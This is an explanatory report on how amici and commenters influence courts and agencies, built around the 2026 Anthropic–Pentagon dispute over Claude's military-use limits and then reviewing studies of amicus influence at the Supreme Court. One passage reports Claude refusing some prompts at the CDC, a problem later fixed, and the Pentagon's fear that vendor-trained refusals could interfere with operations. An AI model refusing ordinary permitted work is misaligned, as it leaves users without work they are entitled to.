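# How coalitions of firms, researchers and veterans influence courts and agencies on AI safeguards

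## The Pentagon dispute and the ways outsiders take part in a legal decision

An amicus brief is a written argument that someone outside a lawsuit gives to the court. Its author is called an amicus (plural amici), from the Latin *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court". Companies, campaign groups and professional bodies in the United States have long used these briefs to argue to judges about questions that affect more than the two sides in a case. They also try to influence federal agencies by sending written comments on proposed rules.

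In 2026 many outsiders took up AI safeguards, the limits on what an AI system does or on what its users may do with it, in response to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War in the 2026 court papers) declared the company a security risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts. Employees of rival companies, retired officers, trade associations and others filed overlapping briefs in both courts, nearly all supporting Anthropic. The courts ruled opposite ways.

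### Limits in the model and limits in the contract

Anthropic restricts Claude through training, monitoring and contract terms, and much of the legal fight was about which of these the Pentagon had reason to fear.

Training shapes a model before any customer has it, so a refusal learned in training carries over to every deployment. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks outright, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a set of written principles that it calls a constitution. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), describes both.

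In the commercial version of Claude, software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in. Monitoring is more limited in Claude Gov, the separate version for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August judgment in the San Francisco case, the Claude Gov monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does.

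The contract limits are in a usage policy, a list of things that customers promise not to do with Claude. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public one and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would itself identify a target and launch the strike.

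The dispute was entirely about those two restrictions, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon got Claude through contractors such as Palantir, a defense software company, and ran it on classified systems cut off from outside networks. Once Anthropic had handed the model over, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed Claude model also does not change by itself. To change one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. If an officer had used Claude in a forbidden way, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else and then complain that the contract had been broken.

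Training was therefore Anthropic's only technical means of control, and the company could use it only before delivery. The Pentagon's better arguments depend on this point.

### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in November 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, while the two restrictions were in force. The Pentagon appeared to have no objection to the restrictions until the dispute began, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the March ruling that temporarily blocked the government's measures.

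The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks for the Pentagon, traded emails and draft contract language for three months. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so other companies faced the same demand. By then both sides were also arguing in public. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

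When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain systems on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as a necessity, and the San Francisco judge later counted that contradiction against him.

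On February 26, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it asked for. The next afternoon, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with the company. (Asked about that last ban in court on March 24, the government's lawyer said it had "absolutely no legal effect at all".) OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

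On March 4, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated March 3, each designating it a supply chain risk under a different statute. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### The reasons each side gave

In defending Anthropic's restrictions, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would betray its founding purpose. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

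The Pentagon's case starts from the principle that, within the law, elected leaders and the officials under them decide how the armed forces fight, and suppliers do not get a say. Michael told reporters in February that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". Behind the principle was a practical fear that a commander would need a vendor's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors.

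Michael set out the security argument in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate, that someone with privileged access could poison the training data, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had risen during the talks because of the insistence on terms stricter than the law, the "approval role" he believed Anthropic wanted, the questions about a live operation, and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In its first court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, the department warned that giving Anthropic access to its warfighting infrastructure would bring "unacceptable risk" into its supply chains.

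Parts of the government's case are weak. The government never showed that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and by August it had backed away from the claim. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation the executive had asked about. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

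The worry about training is harder to dismiss. A buyer cannot fully inspect what a model has learned, so it has to trust whoever trained it, and Anthropic openly builds refusals into its models. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument, adding that the quarrel over the live operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining difference is whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic, and the evidence on why it stopped doing so is mixed. The Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic through 2024 and 2025 while the company campaigned for AI regulation, and it acted only when the contract talks failed. The appeals judges stressed this sequence in the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*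 (2026). But Michael's own memo lists criticism in the press among the reasons for the loss of trust.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had provided a different route to court for each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
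| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology and the data on it |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials, make a written finding, notify Congress | Get a joint recommendation from two senior officials, give the supplier notice and 30 days to reply, make a written finding |
| Where a supplier sues | Federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

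Both laws also require the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 lets him delay notifying the supplier if an urgent national security interest requires it, and Hegseth relied on that exception.

The wording matters because Anthropic is an American company that stated its objections openly. To use § 3252, the Pentagon had to fit the company under the word "adversary". Section 4713 has no such word, which leaves more room to include a supplier that nobody calls a foreign agent. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, argues that Congress had covert sabotage in mind in § 4713 too, and that the examples before Congress were the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. It also argues that a real saboteur would have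 quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and then broken them. The government bases its reading on the broad phrase "otherwise manipulate".

Anthropic had to split its challenge between two courts because § 4713, which Congress passed in 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from hearing them. It petitioned that court over the § 4713 letter and filed an ordinary lawsuit in San Francisco over the § 3252 letter. The San Francisco suit also covered the two posts of February 27 and the agencies that acted on the president's order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in a public database of court cases, the suit claimed retaliation for protected speech, denial of due process and several breaches of administrative law. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco in March and again in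 August, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in September, and further review was pending in both cases that autumn.

Neither court had to decide whether the two restrictions were wise. Lin wrote in March that the policy question was "not for this Court to answer". Everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and buy from someone else. They disagreed over whether the government could also lawfully label the company a security risk. An amicus who wanted to explain why autonomous weapons are dangerous therefore had to connect this to a legal question, such as whether Anthropic's stance could reasonably look like a sign of sabotage.

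### How an outsider files

A party to a lawsuit can submit evidence, settle and appeal, and the judgment binds it. An amicus can only offer arguments to the court. An outsider who wants a party's powers has to intervene, meaning join the case, and nobody had done so when Anthropic filed its D.C. Circuit brief in April.

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern federal trial courts, don't address amicus briefs, so judges decide whether to accept them, subject to any local rules. Outsiders usually file a motion asking permission, with the brief attached. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, filed such a motion in San Francisco on March 9, the day Anthropic sued. Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief a day later, marked "proposed" because Judge Lin had not yet accepted it.

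Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29, as it stood during the Anthropic briefing, the federal government and the states could file amicus briefs freely, while anyone else needed the consent of all the parties or the court's permission. The trade group ACT | The App Association (2026) had Anthropic's consent, but the government said only that it did not oppose a timely brief, and the group asked the court for permission. On April 8 the court granted eight such motions in a single order, and later that month it refused one from an individual who had submitted a single page, according to the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

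Rule 29 also caps an amicus brief at half the length of a party's main brief and requires most filers to disclose whether a party's lawyers wrote any of the text or a party helped pay for it. The disclosure gives a judge some protection against a party using an amicus to make its own arguments, but it doesn't cover the amicus's own commercial stake in the result. In the D.C. Circuit, private amici on the same side must share one brief where practicable, and a lawyer who files separately must certify why. This pushes amici toward coalitions before they have thought about strategy. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a joint brief in the Anthropic case, includes such a certificate.

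The Supreme Court is now the easiest of the three courts for an amicus to file in. Since January 2023, its Rule 37 has let an amicus file without anyone's permission, as long as the brief is on time and filed by a lawyer admitted to practice there.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a binding rule generally has to follow a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites written comments, which anyone may send without a lawyer or a fee. The agency must consider the comments and explain the basis of the final rule when publishing it. Courts also require it to answer significant comments, and a judge can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. This gives commenters leverage that an amicus lacks, since a judge may decide a case without mentioning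 any amicus brief.

Outsiders had no such opportunity when the Pentagon designated Anthropic. The designation was a decision about one supplier, not a general rule, and the Act also exempts military functions and public contracts from notice and comment (a separate statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1707, requires public comment on many procurement regulations). Section 4713 provides for a reply only from the supplier. Everyone else had their first formal chance to object when Anthropic went to court.

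## How an outside brief can change a ruling

Judges are free to ignore amicus briefs, so a brief that makes a difference has to give the judge something the parties did not. The Supreme Court's rules describe a helpful amicus brief in much the same way, and the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposes a similar description for the federal appeals courts. The brief might contain a legal argument, facts about people outside the case, wording for the opinion, or a sign that the case matters to many others. How much each helps depends on the question the judge is deciding, which changes as a case goes on.

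### A legal argument the parties left out

In October 2025, President Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service. He relied on a law that allows this when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Illinois and Chicago sued, a trial judge blocked the move, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift the block. The two sides argued about the word "unable", but neither disputed that "regular forces" meant civilian federal officers, such as immigration agents.

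In *Brief of Professor Martin S. Lederman as Amicus Curiae*, Lederman (2025), a Georgetown law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argued that this was a mistake. He wrote that the regular forces were the professional military and that nobody had shown the president would be unable to enforce the law with soldiers. He told the justices that this argument gave them a way to avoid the question the parties were disputing.

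Eight days later, the U.S. Supreme Court told both sides to file new briefs on the meaning of "regular forces" (*Order in Pending Case*, 2025). That December, the Court ruled against the president on this point in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), concluding that the phrase probably means the military.

An argument like Lederman's can fail even if it is right, because American courts normally decide only the questions that the parties raise. The Supreme Court enforced that principle in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020, reprinted by FindLaw). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, collected more than $3.3 million for applications that she knew could not get her clients legal residence. A jury convicted her of encouraging noncitizens to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, her lawyers argued that the law could not apply to her conduct. The appeals judges invited three outside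 groups to address a different theory, that the law was unconstitutional because it would also punish other people's protected speech. The judges gave the groups 20 minutes at the hearing and her lawyer 10, then struck down the law on that theory.

The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the ruling. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called the principle "supple, not ironclad", but wrote that the appeals judges had gone much too far.

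It is hard to predict when the justices will apply this principle. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (November 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a lower court for granting a prisoner relief on a claim he had never made. Little asked in *Party presentation* whether the justices had created "a mysterious new rule". In December, the Court decided *Trump v. Illinois* on a point that Illinois had given up in the lower courts. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the state had waived or forfeited the point "three times over". The majority did not respond to him directly.

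The Illinois case differs from Sineneng-Smith's in ways that probably mattered. The trial judge had already ruled on the meaning of "regular forces", the phrase came from the law the president had invoked, and both sides had time to brief it. A new argument therefore seems most likely to succeed when it offers another reading of a law already in dispute. In the Anthropic cases, an amicus could have tried this with words such as "adversary" or "otherwise manipulate". A new constitutional claim that Anthropic had chosen not to make would have been much riskier.

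Arguments about a court's power to hear a case are an exception, because federal judges must check that power even if nobody raises the issue. *The Amicus Machine* (Larsen and Devins, 2016) reports that in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 case on same-sex marriage in California, five justices asked about a brief on this subject by the lawyer Walter Dellinger. The Court then resolved the case on that ground.

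### Facts about people outside the case

Facts from outsiders are most useful to judges when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that halts an action while the case continues. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) sets out four things the party must show to get one.

| What the party must show | What an outsider can usually add |
|---|---|
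| It is likely to win the case | Legal arguments, but seldom facts |
| Without the order, it is likely to suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair | Confirmation, for example from a customer that has stopped buying |
| The balance of hardship between the two sides favors it | Little, since the question is mainly about the parties |
| The order is in the public interest | Evidence about everyone else |

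In *Winter*, the last two questions, the balance of hardship and the public interest, decided the case. Environmental groups had sued over the Navy's sonar training off southern California, which they said injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts ordered the Navy to shut down its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that restriction without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even if the groups had shown irreparable harm, the public interest in properly trained crews plainly outweighed it. He also criticized the trial judge for covering both questions in one long sentence.

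A trial judge needs substantial material on the public interest, and the parties may not be the best source. Anthropic could describe its own lost contracts, but other suppliers knew more about how the blacklist would affect them. Judge Lin's March order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the amici's accounts of harm to the public.

*Winter* also makes it harder for outsiders to dispute the military's position. Roberts gave great weight to sworn statements from senior Navy officers about why the training mattered, though he added that military interests do not always prevail. An amicus who argues that an order would not harm the armed forces will usually contradict statements like these.

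Facts about third parties count for much less when the question is what a statute means. If Congress used "adversary" to mean a hostile foreign power, it doesn't matter how many American firms a broader reading would hurt. But sometimes a reading would have such bad consequences that Congress is unlikely to have intended it. In *King v. Burwell*, a 2015 case about health insurance subsidies, economists warned in an amicus brief that one reading of the law would wreck insurance markets. Roberts rejected that reading, and Larsen and Devins think he relied substantially on the economists.

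Outsiders have less room to introduce facts later in a case. At summary judgment, a judge rules without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. The parties supply that evidence, and an unsworn statement in an amicus brief doesn't count. When the challenge is to an agency's decision, the judge usually looks only at the administrative record, the material the agency had when it acted. A firm's account of customers it lost in April doesn't help the judge decide what Hegseth knew in March. An amicus can still argue about the law or point out gaps in the record. In the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin called the government's record "slim". The D.C. Circuit's review of the § 4713 designation was similar.

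The court weighs the public interest again if the plaintiff wins and asks for a permanent injunction. Roberts wrote in *Winter* that the same balance would have ruled out a permanent order against the sonar training.

### Who checks an outsider's facts

Facts in an amicus brief do not go through the checks used at a trial, where witnesses testify under oath, the other side cross-examines them, and the judge can exclude an unreliable expert. The legal scholar Allison Orr Larsen considers this a serious defect. In *The Trouble With Amicus Facts*, Larsen (2014) studied how the Supreme Court uses such briefs for general facts about the world, such as whether violent video games harm children. Over five years, one in five of the justices' citations to amicus briefs supported a factual claim. The parties had contested fewer than a third of those claims in their own briefs. More than two-thirds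 of the time, the justice cited only the amicus brief, not the study behind it.

Larsen also checked some of the sources and found amici citing research they had paid for, figures that existed only in their own files, and methods that other experts seriously questioned. The American College of Pediatricians, a socially conservative group founded to oppose adoption by gay couples, is easily confused with the American Academy of Pediatrics, which supports such adoptions. Important rulings can rest partly on briefs like these. When the Supreme Court struck down part of a Texas abortion law in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the majority quoted from at least five amicus briefs, according to *Retooling the Amicus Machine*.

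Defenders of amicus briefs usually argue that judges know what they are reading. Judge Richard Posner, a well-known critic of the briefs, called them "advocacy documents", and a judge who shares that view can discount them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who liked them, said they help turn judges into "educated lay persons" on technical subjects. Larsen later took a kinder view of the briefs. She and Neal Devins argue that lawyers who specialize in Supreme Court cases protect their reputations because they will need the justices' trust again.

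Judges can discount an amicus's claims for bias most easily when the amicus describes its own affairs. A judge can see why a software company dislikes a rule and still believe its account of which products the rule would affect. Discounting is harder when the claim is about how often AI models make a certain kind of mistake, because the judge may not know how far off the figure could be. Reputation is also a weak check in a fast-moving trial court, where many amici have never appeared before the judge and may never return.

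In the fast-moving California case, *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (Lin, 2026) accepted five briefs on March 12 and let other amici file without permission. Those supporting Anthropic had until the next afternoon to file, and those supporting the government had until March 17. Each side had to include any response to the amici in its own injunction briefing, so the government could answer them but could not question them.

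Larsen's proposals include limits on the number of amici who supply facts, more openness about their data and methods, advance notice of the factual questions that matter, and a duty to respond to significant contrary evidence.

### Borrowed wording and signs of importance

Once a judge has settled on a result, a good brief can still help the judge explain it. It might offer a definition, a plain description of a technical system, or a rule narrow enough to adopt without deciding future cases. By then, the brief is more likely to affect the ruling's scope than who wins. It will not help if a party has already made the point well or if the wording is too slanted for a judge to use.

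Similar wording is also poor evidence of where an idea came from. Political scientists look for it with plagiarism-detection software, but an amicus and a party may share phrases because the same lawyers coordinated both briefs. Larsen and Devins describe this coordination at the Supreme Court, where "wranglers" recruit groups to file and match them with expert lawyers, while "whisperers" keep the briefs from repeating or contradicting one another. In *King v. Burwell*, the government had a private Supreme Court specialist recruit and coordinate the amici on its side. Judges may therefore think a party's supporters are acting independently when one lawyer recruited most of them.

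The disclosure rules of the federal appeals courts reveal only part of this, because an amicus need not say whether a party's lawyer recruited it or suggested its topic. A committee of judges and lawyers has been revising these rules for several years. It dropped a plan to make groups name new members who fund a brief, partly because it worried that disclosure would discourage people from taking part (Eid, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*). The revised rule would still require an amicus to disclose that a party owns or controls it. In June 2026, a higher committee approved sending the revision to the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, according to the U.S. Courts' *DRI Center for Law and Public Policy (23-AP-A)*.

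Briefs, coordinated or not, can show that a case matters beyond the parties. This helps most when a court chooses its own cases, as the Supreme Court usually does. Its law clerks look through thousands of petitions, and briefs from affected industries or states can help one stand out. The signal is much weaker after the Court has taken a case, because almost every case then has amicus briefs. In the 2014–15 term, 98 percent did, and outsiders filed nearly 800 briefs in all. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit had to hear Anthropic's challenge, so the signal could at most affect how much attention they gave it. It could matter more if either case reached the Supreme Court.

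### Why a citation does not prove influence

Outsiders can look for signs that a brief had an effect, such as whether the court cites it, borrows its wording, or changes the issue it decides. The issue changed in *Trump v. Illinois*. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How a Scholar Nudged the Supreme Court Toward Its Troop Deployment Ruling* describes the decision as heavily influenced by Lederman. SCOTUSblog more cautiously says that the Court's question "echoed" his argument.

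None of the opinions cites Lederman's brief. The majority attributes the issue to the trial judge, who had already ruled that "regular forces" meant the military. The government had mentioned that ruling in a footnote to its application, so the justices and their clerks could have found the point without Lederman. He had also asked the justices to leave open whether the president could legally use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, but the majority made that question central to its ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's narrower concurrence was closer to Lederman's approach. Still, the brief probably helped, because the parties had dropped the issue and the Court asked about it eight days after he filed.

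A citation can also overstate a brief's influence. A judge who has already made up her mind may cite a brief because it states her view well or shows that respectable people share it. Repeated references at different stages of a case are better evidence of influence. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 case about race in university admissions, a brief for former military leaders came up repeatedly at oral argument. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then cited it in the majority opinion and mentioned it when she announced the decision. The justices clearly took the brief seriously, but O'Connor might have voted the same way without it. Researchers have compared many cases to try to find out whether briefs change votes.

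## What studies of courts have measured

Researchers have compared amicus briefs with court decisions since at least 1971, when the political scientist Steven Puro finished a dissertation on the subject. Most of this research covers the US Supreme Court, because its records are the easiest to collect. Some researchers ask whether briefs help get a case heard or help a side win, and newer studies measure how much of a brief's wording ends up in the opinion. None of these studies is an experiment, because briefs are not filed at random.

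### How briefs can look useful without doing anything

Suppose sides with an amicus brief win 70 percent of their cases and sides without one win 40 percent. Some or all of that 30-point gap could be a selection effect, because groups choose which cases to join. If they prefer likely winners, the sides they support will win more often even if the judges never read the briefs.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 claims are strong and win 80 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and win 30 percent. The briefs do not affect any of the outcomes.

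| | With a brief | Won | Without a brief | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong claims | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Weak claims | 100 | 30 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All claims | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

The 30-point gap in the last row exists only because four-fifths of the briefs went to strong claims.

If briefs had no effect, a researcher who knew how strong each claim was could find that by comparing cases with equally strong claims. Researchers try to do this by matching each case that had a brief with a similar case that had none, or by using regression to estimate the effect of a brief while holding other factors constant. But no database records how strong a claim was, so they rely on stand-ins, such as the type of party, the subject of the case and the judges' politics.

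If such a stand-in sorts the 1,000 claims correctly 80 percent of the time, claims that look strong win 77 percent of the time with a brief and 55 percent without one. Claims that look weak win 55 percent of the time with a brief and 33 percent without one. The control cuts the gap from 30 points to 22, but the briefs still cause none of the remaining gap. The controls in real studies may sort claims less accurately than that.

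Groups that file amicus briefs choose their cases. Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, suggest that frequent filers may back the side they expect to win in order to build credibility with the justices. Puro thought groups might back likely winners to look good to their members. Black (2018), in a dissertation on the federal appeals courts, found that groups join the cases that best serve their goals and help keep the organization going. An economist writing for SCOTUSblog has proposed using the number of amicus briefs to measure a case's importance, which treats the briefs as a result of the case's features.

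The bias can also run the other way, if groups tend to help the side that is likely to lose. Kearney and Merrill mention a study by Susan Lawrence, who found that lawyers for the poor did worse at the Supreme Court when amici supported them. This is probably because the amici joined the most difficult cases, not because their briefs hurt the lawyers' clients. So a study that finds no effect may be as misleading as one that finds a large effect.

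### Getting the Supreme Court to take a case

The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases from petitions for certiorari, which are requests to review a lower court's ruling. *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court* (Caldeira and Wright, 1988) covers all 1,906 petitions from paying parties in the 1982 term, of which the Court granted 145. At least one amicus brief accompanied 148 petitions, and the Court granted 36 percent of those, compared with 5 percent of the rest. Additional supporting briefs raised the odds further. These results held after controlling for other factors that lead the justices to take a case, such as disagreement among the lower courts.

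Forty petitions drew a brief against review, and Caldeira and Wright found that even these briefs made the Court more likely to take the case, though the effect was smaller. They concluded that the justices respond more to the presence of a brief than to its argument, because any brief is a sign that a case matters to people other than the parties.

Selection is another possible explanation. A trade association has little reason to pay for a brief against a petition that the Court will probably deny, so the opposing briefs may have gone to petitions that the Court was already likely to grant. The control for lower-court disagreement only partly addresses this, because an experienced lawyer can judge a petition by much more than whether lower courts disagree. Zuber, Sommer and Parent, in *Setting the Agenda of the United States Supreme Court?*, studied the filing decision itself and found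 that certain factors influence how many briefs a petition attracts.

Briefs probably help a petition stand out, but the ratio of 36 to 5 must overstate how much. Of the 145 successful petitions in 1982, 91 had no brief. *Court Procedures* again found an effect using newer data. Feldman (2025) analyzed 6,273 resolved petitions in *The Power Players Behind Supreme Court Petitions* and quotes a later finding that the influence of these briefs has steadily declined. This decline would be expected if briefs work as a signal and more petitions now have them.

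If either Anthropic ruling reaches this stage, the company's supporters would have a good reason to file in favor of review. Anyone who wants the justices to leave a ruling alone may do better not to file.

### Who wins

Puro's dissertation covered amicus briefs in Supreme Court cases from the 1920 term to the 1966 term. Amici backed the winning side 55 percent of the time, and their success rate rose from 44 percent in the earliest years to 60 percent in the last. Puro did not conclude that the briefs influenced the outcomes, because the Court favored liberal positions in that period and the groups that filed most often were liberal.

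Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan tried to get around this in 1993 by comparing matched pairs of cases, as Kearney and Merrill describe. Each pair had one case in which interest groups had filed briefs for only one side and one in which neither side had amicus support. Both cases came from the same term, involved the same kinds of parties (a business against a state government, for example) and fell into the same one of 13 subject categories. In the 132 pairs they found from ten terms between 1967 and 1987, parties with amicus support won about as often as parties without it.

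The study matched cases crudely, treating all labor disputes as one issue and all cases about judicial power as another. With only 132 pairs, chance alone could move the difference between the two win rates by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect of five or ten points.

The law professors Kearney and Merrill had far more data. They recorded the result and the number of briefs on each side in all 6,141 cases the Court heard between its 1946 and 1995 terms. When nobody filed an amicus brief, the petitioner (the side that asked the Court for review) won 60 percent of the time. Petitioners probably have this advantage because the justices tend to take cases they think the lower court got wrong.

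The table shows how far the petitioner's win rate differed from that 60 percent when only one side had amicus briefs. Positive numbers favor the petitioner and negative numbers favor the respondent, the opposing party. The number of cases is in parentheses. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government at the Supreme Court, is a special case, so Kearney and Merrill repeated the comparison without the cases in which that office took part.

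| Briefs on one side only | For petitioner, all cases | For petitioner, no Solicitor General | For respondent, all cases | For respondent, no Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +7 (545) | +6 (204) | −4 (400) | −15 (155) |
| Two | +11 (165) | +19 (61) | −10 (146) | −24 (53) |
| Three or more | −1 (121) | +9 (41) | −4 (112) | 0 (40) |

One or two unopposed amicus briefs seem to help a good deal. They helped respondents more than petitioners once the Solicitor General's influence was excluded. Kearney and Merrill think this is because petitioners usually need a skilled lawyer to get the Court's attention, while respondents are more likely to have a lawyer who leaves gaps for an amicus to fill.

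The effect is fragile, though. In a regression, one unopposed brief raised the petitioner's odds of winning by about 27 percent, enough to move a 60 percent chance to roughly 66 percent. Two raised the odds by about 50 percent, enough to move the same chance to roughly 69 percent. Kearney and Merrill then separated out four frequent filers: the Solicitor General, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the AFL-CIO union federation and the states. The briefs from everyone else no longer had a statistically significant effect. There may have been too few cases left to detect one, or the frequent filers may have produced the whole pattern.

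The two studies' results on this point are closer than they seem. Songer and Sheehan counted only briefs from interest groups and found no effect. Kearney and Merrill found little effect once they set the frequent filers aside.

The Solicitor General is the only amicus whose success is undisputed. The petitioner's win rate rose by 17 points when that office supported the petitioner and fell by 26 when it supported the respondent. The ACLU's support for petitioners was associated with a gain of about 6 points, and the AFL-CIO's with a gain of less than 3. In a dispute like Anthropic's, the Solicitor General would be arguing the other side. Having that office as the petitioner doubled the petitioner's odds, a larger effect than that of one or two supporting briefs.

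The bottom row of the table matters most for large coalitions. Kearney and Merrill wanted to test an idea from Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), that the Court might simply follow organized opinion. In that case, the Court let psychotherapists keep their patients' disclosures out of federal trials. Fourteen briefs supported that result and none opposed it. No other case in the fifty years was so lopsided. In the less lopsided cases, sides with three or more unopposed briefs did little better than sides with none, except for petitioners in the 41 cases without the Solicitor General.

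Kearney and Merrill doubted that the justices were punishing anyone for filing too many briefs. They thought it more likely that high-profile cases attract large numbers of briefs and that the justices already have firm views in those cases. This is another selection effect, and it may make the briefs look less influential than they are.

#### Counting briefs against weighing groups

Later researchers studied each justice's vote instead of the case's result, which let them control for the justice's politics. The political scientist Paul Collins did this in *Friends of the Court* (2004) and in a 2008 book, *Friends of the Supreme Court*. He found that a side with more briefs than its opponent was more likely to win votes. He also tested whether briefs work by showing how many people a ruling would affect, in which case the number of organizations that sign should matter, or by giving justices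 information, in which case the number of separate briefs should matter more. He found that information was the better explanation.

His design deserves more weight than the matched pairs because it uses many more observations and accounts for both ideology and the Solicitor General. But the nine votes in a case are not independent tests, because every justice considers the same arguments, strong or weak. Counting briefs is also a rough way to measure information, because many repeat each other. In *Friendly Fire*, a dissertation on the 2007 to 2012 period, Scott (2013) also found that briefs move the votes of justices across the ideological range.

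Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013), in *Quality Over Quantity*, argued that counting briefs misses something important, because a brief from a well-known group may get a closer reading than one from an obscure group. They measured each group's standing by looking at who signed briefs with whom. A group scored highly if it had signed alongside other groups that also scored highly:

λxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

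Here xᵢ is the score of group *i*, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if groups *i* and *j* signed a brief together and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the scale. For each case between 1946 and 2001, the researchers took the highest-scoring group on each side.

A better-connected group on the liberal side made a liberal vote more likely when the two sides had filed similar numbers of briefs, as they usually do. Connections made little difference when the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side. The effect also depended on the justice's own ideology.

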